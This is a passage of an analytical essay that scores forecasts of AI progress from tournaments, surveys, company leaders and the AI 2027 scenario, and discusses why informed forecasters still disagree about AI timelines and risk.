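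Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The experts' lead on AI disappeared in the overall results partly because they did worse on climate technology. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median expert predicted a 2024 cost of $3.50 a kilogram and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, and superforecasters by a factor of 32.

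The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so these results could mean that the AI experts know their subject better than the climate experts know theirs. Another possible explanation is that people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly. That tendency would make their forecasts more accurate in a fast-moving field and less accurate in a slow one, even if they had no special insight into either.

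The typical individual in either group did worse than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions suited these rules, because they asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. The AI benchmark questions were different, and "no change" would have been a terrible forecast for them. Still, anyone who offers a judgement about AI should be able to explain why it's better than extending the recent trend.

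The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend. Expertise did matter, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

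The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose views about the long run deserve more weight. They divided participants into four groups by their scores on the resolved questions and compared what each group thought about risks up to 2100. They found no pattern, and the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero.

A modest link between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they are could have gone unnoticed. With 169 people, chance alone would often produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of a person's skill, which pulls any measured correlation towards zero. Still, this tournament is not evidence that more accurate forecasters are either more or less worried.

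### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress to the end of that year. It got 421 responses, mostly from its newsletter readers and X followers. Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior people who expected a lot from AI soon. Half of them thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
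|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2%, then 24% after OpenAI's o3 model | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
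| Cybench (professional hacking-competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Epoch AI found two likely mistakes in the reasoning that a few dozen respondents had written down. Some hadn't extended the existing trend because they thought the test looked hard. Others thought companies would hold back high hacking scores to avoid unwelcome scrutiny.

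The survey organisers were partly to blame for the revenue miss. They gave respondents a starting value that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting value gives only $19.2 billion.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about what you'd get by saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to conclude much.

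People who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well. The second group was slightly ahead, by an amount that could easily be chance. A year of results may not show which group was right about HLMI. The first group did tend to forecast higher benchmark scores, but someone can also expect AGI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI says this is a crucial difference between Lifland, who expected AGI early, and Erdil, who expected it late. Two people who differ in this way could agree about every score in the table and still be decades apart on AGI, so no number of accurate benchmark forecasts would settle their disagreement.

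LEAP's forecasters are a broader group and have expected slower progress. When Todd joined the panel in August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

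The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, five years earlier than the median expert had expected. The test was small, though. As a reader commented under the post, the hard section had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had solved three between them, but no single model had solved more than one.

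People have slightly exaggerated how far off forecasters were on METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The Mythos preview's result in May 2026 exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year but was about 10% below the experts' and superforecasters' medians. With more than seven months left, though, it was very likely that some model would close that gap.

Forecasts that AI has "already overtaken" may make the panel look less accurate than it is. If someone predicts a score of 32% by the end of 2026, a higher score in March would show that the forecast was too low, but nobody can know it was too high until the year ends. The first misses to appear are therefore nearly always underestimates, and a fair score has to wait until every question in a set reaches its deadline. The AI Digest survey can be scored fairly because all its questions ran to the end of 2025. On its benchmarks,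 the forecasters were close on two, too high on one and too low on two, a much milder bias than the list of LEAP's misses suggests.

Extending the trend would have beaten many of these forecasts, but a forecaster has to decide which trend to extend. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. This was a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty, but the faster trend continued and those forecasts were too low. They would have been too high if progress had slowed.

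The annual State of AI Report, written by investors, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of 69 predictions up to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The report deserves credit for publishing its failures, but it doesn't attach probabilities to its predictions, so readers can't tell whether a 48% success rate is excellent for bold predictions or poor for safe ones.

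### How solid the mathematics results are

The largest apparent miss is in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, according to Todd, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that it had solved one of them.

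The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model and directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, found a case in which they do. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), this took 88 hours. Hardly anyone had predicted it. Shortly before, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* had described the remaining Millennium problems as equally out of reach for AI and people.

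Mathematicians have not finished checking the proof. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone, but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". In late October, Todd wrote that nobody had yet formally validated the result and that doing so could take several years. The 2054 forecast was therefore probably about 28 years too late, but this is not yet certain.

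Other results from 2026 have had better checks:

- In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI systems' answers to ten hard problems. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that four systems between them earned a passing grade on seven.
- In July, several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).
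- The same post counts more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled by mid-August with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers confirmed. A proof checker is a program that verifies every logical step, so a hidden gap in the argument is very unlikely to get through.

Todd also says that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October, but that count originates with OpenAI.

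The checked results already show that researchers' forecasts for mathematics were much too slow, even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails. In 2016, the latest median date researchers gave for any of the 32 milestones was 2066, for proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. In 2022, it was 2037. By April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) judged some AI results comparable to discoveries in professional journals. That is a lower standard than top journals, but the Navier–Stokes result would meet both if it holds up.

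The result may never count on Metaculus, though. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Before the announcement, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together, so it could fail the first condition. By contrast, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving such a problem, which this result would satisfy if the proof is correct. One achievement could therefore resolve two similar questions in opposite ways, and a low probability would look right on Metaculus but wrong in LEAP's survey.

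### Capabilities and social effects

Many people sum up records like these by saying that forecasters underestimate AI's capabilities and overestimate its effects on society. Epoch AI cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version, which is that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

The first half of this mostly holds for tests with checkable answers that a language model can take at a computer. Forecasts were too low for all of the tests above except SWE-bench Verified. It holds less well elsewhere. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about laundry and several games. In January 2026, the forecaster behind Planned Obsolescence made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and scored them in August with help from two AI models. Progress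 in mathematics was well ahead of the predictions. Progress in logistics was roughly on schedule, with no sign that an AI had organised a wedding by itself and no clear case of one running a child's birthday party.

The evidence that forecasters overestimate AI's social effects is weaker. The clearest example is the AI Digest question about public concern, and Epoch AI suspects that many people just entered a round number such as 1% or 2%. People sometimes cite the Metaculus tournament too, because its crowd overestimated everything except benchmarks. But the other questions covered things like the number of new research papers and the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Prieto himself doubted that some of these questions had much to do with AI progress.

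Revenue is the main counterexample. It is one of the better indicators of use because it measures what customers will pay for, and both AI Digest's respondents and LEAP's superforecasters greatly underestimated it. Todd adds that most LEAP forecasters expected people to use AI in 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. He also says that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

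In 2023, Alexander argued against adjusting forecasts to correct for suspected bias. Forecasters know about their possible biases and try to allow for them, he wrote, so a reader who adjusts the result is replacing hundreds of people's guesses about those biases with one quick guess. His argument was stronger then, when people could point to errors in either direction. After three more years of mostly one-sided misses on benchmarks, some correction to benchmark forecasts is reasonable. It's less clear how much earlier to move the LEAP experts' 2050 date for AGI, because that date also depends on price, on every non-physical occupation and on what the panel will agree to call AGI, none of which the scored questions tested.

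### Forecasts more than five years ahead

Very few of these scores are for long-range forecasts. The AI Digest forecasts looked about one year ahead, and the LEAP forecasts that AI has already exceeded had mostly been public for less than a year. The resolved questions from the 2022 tournament covered three years at most. Some Metaculus questions had deadlines more than six years away, but Prieto did his analysis less than four years after the tournament began.

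The 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones, which Levermore scored after five and a half years, appear to be the only sizeable set of probabilistic AI forecasts with a horizon of five years or more that anyone has scored. They all came from one survey, one person judged the outcomes, and many of those outcomes depended on the same advance in language models. Levermore warned that accuracy on these milestones might not carry over to longer-range questions. The researchers' median even-odds date was 2026 for 15 of the 32 milestones, so scoring them again now could test many more of these dates, over a full decade.

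The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

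## Whether people close to the AI companies forecast better

Most of the forecasters scored so far worked from published results. People inside AI companies have more information because they use new models before customers do, see which experiments failed, and know how much computing power is on order. If this information improves forecasts at all, it should improve those that look one to three years ahead, because research plans and hardware orders extend about that far.

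The Navier–Stokes result shows how large insiders' advantage can be. OpenAI got it with an unreleased model, so for a short time some of its staff knew of a proof that hardly anyone outside the company expected. But those staff already knew the result, so they weren't forecasting it. It's less obvious that insiders do better when they, like outsiders, have to guess.

A fair test would require asking insiders and outsiders the same dated questions, fixing the criteria beforehand, and choosing the sample without knowing the outcomes. Company leaders give so many interviews that anyone choosing afterwards could accurately list five good predictions or five bad ones, depending on the case they wanted to make.

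No comparison published by late 2026 seems to meet all these conditions. The AI Digest survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* had fixed questions and a fixed deadline, but most of the answers came from newsletter readers and X followers. The experts who matched the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament qualified through their knowledge of their fields, and few of them probably had access to unreleased systems.

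### Todd's ranking

In October 2026, Todd ranked the groups by how well they had forecast the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly the only group to expect too much, though in his view only a little too much. He suggests as a rule of thumb that whatever leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to eighteen months.

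Whether a twelve-month delay is "a little" depends on what you measure. It is short for someone planning a career. But METR's time horizon has lately doubled every four months, and at that rate a forecast that comes true twelve months late was eight times too high for its original date.

The ranking also compares different kinds of statement. Superforecasters, experts and the public gave LEAP numerical forecasts with deadlines, while leaders made their claims in speeches and interviews, and Todd chose which of those claims to count. He has some stake in the answer. Many readers of his March 2025 article on AGI by 2030 accused him of believing company hype, and he now argues that the hype was nearly right.

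He scores his own forecasts too. Three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had stated, and the two misses both predicted much slower progress than occurred. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. He traces some of his errors to treating benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when on a steady logarithmic trend a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected this and one other mistake at the end of 2025. He didn't need a company's secrets to make those corrections, so at least some of the gap between outsiders and insiders comes from how people use public data.

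Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the recent results in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". This is only weak evidence that being close to the AI companies improves forecasts, because Schmidt had left Google years before, and when many people make bold forecasts, one will often turn out to be right.

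### Three predictions by company leaders

In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he thought a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away. He added that AI *might* be writing essentially all code within twelve months. Only the first statement was a firm prediction, though people often quote the second as if he had expected it to happen.

The six months ended in September 2025. In October, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked if he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* used public statements and private conversations with staff to estimate the real share at that time. The verdict depends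 on which code counts:

| What counts as "the code" | AI's share in October 2025 | Had it reached 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software work, at any company | No estimate, but further from 90% than at Anthropic | No |
| Lines that Anthropic merged into shared code | About 50% | No |
| The same, but only on Anthropic's most automated teams | About 90% | Yes |
| Any useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone ran once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Possibly |

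A listener in March would most naturally have understood Amodei's claim as the first row describes it, and Redwood Research chose the second row as a charitable reading. Redwood expected the share of merged code to reach 90% 9 to 15 months after the prediction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction. Amodei's claim roughly fits Todd's rule on this reading but was much further off on the first.

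The miss alone shouldn't reduce Amodei's credibility much. Redwood Research takes "three to six months" to imply about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for failure. The post's author had expected failure and would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, meaning the author gave the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did. Even someone certain of failure would have won only log₂(1/0.35), or about 1.5 bits.

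Amodei's later statements are more worrying. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and an Anthropic employee told a conference that the figure was 90%. Both were describing their own company at the time, not forecasting, and if the estimate of 50% is right, their figures were much too high. People inside a company may have access to a number without having looked it up, so Redwood Research distrusts Amodei's offhand remarks. It does believe the specific figures in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents published with its models, because more people check them.

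Sam Altman of OpenAI made a vaguer prediction in January 2025. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI agents may join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Because he said "may", almost nothing could have proved him wrong. If we ignore that word, his claim about agents joining the workforce holds up fairly well for programming, since Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. But agents that book trips and order food struggled to find regular users. Whether agents changed companies' output depends on what "materially" means and which companies you look at.

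Elon Musk allowed less room for error when, according to Gizmodo, he predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That could only be true if he meant particular subjects, and even in mathematics it would be doubtful. Google DeepMind's system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42, but some of the teenage contestants scored higher. By early 2026, Musk had moved the date back a year, to the end of 2026.

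AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts all three predictions as misses. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026 came true. In that one, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't work at an AI company, bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and cautious ones rarely get much attention, so its list will make any group look rash.

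Critics can also wrongly accuse leaders of moving a deadline when the leaders have made a different prediction. In January 2026, Amodei said that AI might be 6 to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work from start to finish, which sets the deadline at January 2027. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* treats this as a new date for the old prediction that AI would write 90% of the code. But doing the whole job is much harder than writing 90% of the code, because it includes deciding what to build and finding out why it fails.

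Amodei's forecasts of something close to AGI are a better example of drift. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls him saying in an August 2023 interview that something much like AGI was two to three years away, which meant 2025 or 2026. By January 2025 he was saying 2026 or 2027, so his date had slipped by about a year in about seventeen months.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains many predictions made at once, so nobody could choose which to include after seeing the outcomes. Its main author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, but he and his colleagues wrote it without access to AI companies' unreleased systems. They graded it themselves in early 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

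For each quantity, such as revenue or a benchmark score, the group estimated how fast the real value was changing compared with the scenario. If a change that takes six months in the scenario took twelve in reality, the pace is 50%. They averaged within categories before averaging across them, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. This gave an overall pace of 58–66%. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75%, and the median would have been 84%. The group had good reasons for its method, and it's reassuring that the method gave the lowest of these results.

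The individual results vary widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, the scenario has AI going from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon moved at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. The graph that the group had originally published contained an error, and the higher figure comes from correcting it.

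The worst result concerned how much AI speeds up AI research, which the group calls uplift. In the newsletter Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that the pace for uplift was only 17% and argued that this was the most important part of the forecast. The whole scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start. If, to use invented numbers, they had expected uplift to go from 1.3 to 1.5 and later decided that it had gone from 1.1 to 1.3, then it rose by as much as they had expected, but measured from their original starting value of 1.3 it didn't rise at all. Their reply is fair about the speed of change, but in making it they also concede that they were wrong about conditions at the time they were writing, much as Amodei was about his company's code.

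By August 2026 the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%. Part of the rise reflects real developments. Todd notes that the scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group had also removed older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the poor result on SWE-bench Verified no longer counted. Comparing the two estimates therefore doesn't show how much AI progress sped up. The group also admits to a large error about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and says there is little sign that the Chinese government is consolidating the country's AI companies, which the scenario has it doing by mid-2026.

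The group graded its own predictions, which is a weakness, although it published its spreadsheet so that others could check the grading. The written predictions are harder to check than the numbers. One reader objected that the scenario describes companies updating their models "frequently" but doesn't define the word, which he had taken to mean every day or week.

All these grades cover the slow part of the scenario, before AI takes over AI research during 2027 and progress becomes far faster than anything before it. A forecaster could get 2025 and 2026 exactly right and still be wrong about that acceleration. The scenario was also faster than some of its authors expected. Lifland's median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, so progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace counts less against his forecast than against the scenario.

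Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* has had a somewhat similar result. In *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), an outside grader found three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade), two open and two too early to judge. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI but left before making these forecasts. Perhaps working there mostly made them willing to take trends seriously, which outsiders can learn to do from published data.

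### Developers forecasting their own work

METR ran an unusually well-controlled test of whether people can judge AI's effect on work they know well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones allowed AI tools so that harder tasks wouldn't end up mostly in one group.

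For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers predicted that it would take 76 minutes with AI, experts in economics predicted 61 and experts in machine learning predicted 62. It actually took 119. The developers, who knew the work best, were closer than either group of outside experts, but all three groups wrongly expected AI to save time. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut the time to about 80 minutes.

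The trial involved few people and early-2025 tools, and the developers already knew their projects very well, which may have left AI less to contribute. The slowdown therefore can't be generalized to all programmers, but the trial does show that experienced people can use a tool for months and misjudge whether it's saving them time. This matters for company forecasts because much of what outsiders hear about progress inside the companies comes from staff impressions. In Anthropic's employee surveys, the reported coding speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Kokotajlo thinks the employees probably overestimate the effect, and his own median estimate was 2 times.

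The trial also explains some of the error about uplift in *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR hadn't yet published the result when the scenario came out.

METR's 2026 follow-up found that AI now made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, so a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 83 to 96 minutes with it. METR thinks this estimate of the speedup is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. If so, the 76 minutes that developers had predicted for 2025 may have been about right a year later. Their forecast would then resemble the better forecasts by company leaders, which were too early but not unreasonable.

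### Money and sincerity

Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps an AI company attract ambitious staff and persuade investors to pay now for profits that don't exist yet. The effect on regulation is harder to predict, since officials who believe the company may treat it as an indispensable adviser or try to restrain it. The same commenter who recalled Amodei's earlier date concludes that statements by chief executives are weak evidence, and prefers experts and forecasters outside the companies.

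A Redwood Research post describes Anthropic's conflicting incentives. The company gains from exaggerating progress and from claiming that its predictions came true. But its plans for reducing the risk of catastrophe rely on people trusting what it says about its systems, and each exaggeration weakens that trust. The post's author worries that if Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 turns out to be wrong, the company will be late to admit it.

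Leaders' interests don't always favour dramatic claims. In 2025 Altman warned that whole categories of jobs could vanish, and Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* reports that both had softened their tone by May 2026, when their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then. He may have been reassuring future shareholders. He may also have been responding to evidence, such as the Yale Budget Lab's finding of no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI. Either explanation fits what he said and when he said it, so the change of tone can't show which is right.

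Sincerity is easier to judge when a statement goes against the speaker's interests. In August 2026, Altman said "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", explaining that he had expected AI to disrupt software businesses soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. According to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*, OpenAI was trailing Anthropic in revenue and valuation, and had reportedly postponed its share sale to the following year. The commentator Ed Zitron mocked him for choosing the worst possible moment. This looks like a real concession, although a promise of slow and smooth change may also calm the public. Altman was also talking about how quickly the economy adapts, and didn't say that he had overestimated the technology.

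Kokotajlo is a clearer case. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him valuable shares, the New York Times reported that year. He has kept predicting early AGI and warning about it since then, so OpenAI's share price can't be his motive. But his public reputation is now tied to early dates, which puts a different pressure on his forecasts.

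In April 2026, AI Futures Project wrote that some AI company researchers its forecasters respect expected automated AI research even sooner than the forecasters did, and were saying so in private as well as in public. The private statements make it less likely that these researchers were merely advertising. They could still be wrong, and AI Futures Project gave their claims only a little weight because many other researchers expected it to take longer.

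### How far ahead access helps

Suppose that insiders see new systems four months before everyone else. (The real lead varies, and outsiders rarely know it.) When an outsider forecasts twelve months ahead, an insider is in effect forecasting only eight. If errors grow in proportion to the distance, an insider with a lead of *L* on a forecast over a horizon of *H* avoids this share of the error:

$$\frac{L}{H}$$

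A four-month lead covers 67% of the period for a forecast six months ahead, 33% for one year, 11% for three years and 3% for ten. By this estimate, access helps a great deal in forecasting next spring's models but hardly at all in forecasting 2036. Knowledge of research plans should extend the advantage somewhat, though knowing what a company will try doesn't reveal whether it will work.

Access also helps with forecasting only some subjects. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania thinks AI's proponents were right that it would improve very fast, but he is still waiting for it to transform the world. Insiders can test a model before its release, but they can't tell in advance how quickly hospitals, banks and courts will change their habits. Altman's admission in August was about this. Access helps somewhat with forecasting company revenue, since staff see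 orders and usage before the public does.

For claims about what AI will be able to do within about a year, then, it makes sense to give specific statements from insiders more weight than the median of a general panel, and to allow up to three times as long as the insiders say. Todd proposed the threefold allowance for claims about the next six months, and nothing in the record shows that it works for longer ones. If we apply it to Hassabis's estimate of two to three years from October 2026, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. That range is too wide to settle much, and it includes the Metaculus crowd's median of October 2032, which is public.

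## Why informed people still disagree after sharing their evidence

If two forecasters disagree because each knows something the other doesn't, talking should bring their estimates closer. This may explain some of the gap between insiders and outsiders. But Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, and in April 2026 their dates for the same milestone were still two years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether discussion would close much larger gaps by paying forecasters with opposing views to argue for weeks or months, and the gaps hardly narrowed.

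### Two experiments in persuasion

The institute designed its 2022 tournament to test persuasion as well as accuracy, and offered participants money for both. From June to October, the superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams drawn from their own group, and later joined mixed teams.

After four months of debate, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% and 12%. The debate had barely moved either group, and even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

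The format may partly explain this, since AI was only one of four subjects and few participants could spend long on it. In 2023 the institute ran a smaller project on AI alone, described in its 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, talking and forecasting. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

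Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. The best one they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Based on how participants said they would react to each answer, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. This measure somewhat understates how much sceptics would change their minds. A sceptic who moves from 0.1% to 1% has raised their estimate tenfold, but has closed less than one percentage point of a gap of about 20.

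Both experiments asked about risk as well as speed, so they don't show directly that people can't agree on dates. In the second one, both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of extremely bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics evidently thought AI could become both powerful and dangerous. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly that would happen and whether people would have time to adapt. But the institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been more stubborn than most forecasters.

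### Evidence that fits both views

Experts on automated AI research also failed to agree at a workshop run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to *When AI Builds AI*, the centre's 2026 report on the workshop, some participants expected runaway acceleration once AI systems do most of the work of building better AI, while others expected progress to run into limits. New data may not settle the disagreement soon, because both groups expect much the same thing at first.

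METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is a good example. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff and to data on training, computing power and unreleased models' results. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they were very unsure and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI.

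A doubling like this could happen in two ways. In the first, researchers spend half the time needed for a result thinking and coding, and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the thinking and coding instant, the pace doubles, but even a much better AI can't raise it further without more chips. In the second, AI makes every part of the process twice as efficient, including the use of chips, and the next generation of AI could double the pace again. Measuring only the overall pace in October 2026 would give the same result in both cases.

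METR's own caveats could also support either view. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate may prove too low if AI takes over more kinds of research work.

Some of the best evidence isn't shared publicly. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it's hard to say by how much, and that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust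 METR's judgement, and reasonable people can differ about that.

Staff impressions don't help much. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. By October, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The company's measured progress had only doubled. Even if the staff's estimate is right for individuals, the company wouldn't speed up twelvefold, because staff who write code faster still have to wait for the same chips.

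How much someone should change their mind also depends on what they expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi changed his views only slightly after METR's report because he already believed what the companies were saying. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A doubling was a large surprise for anyone who expected that.

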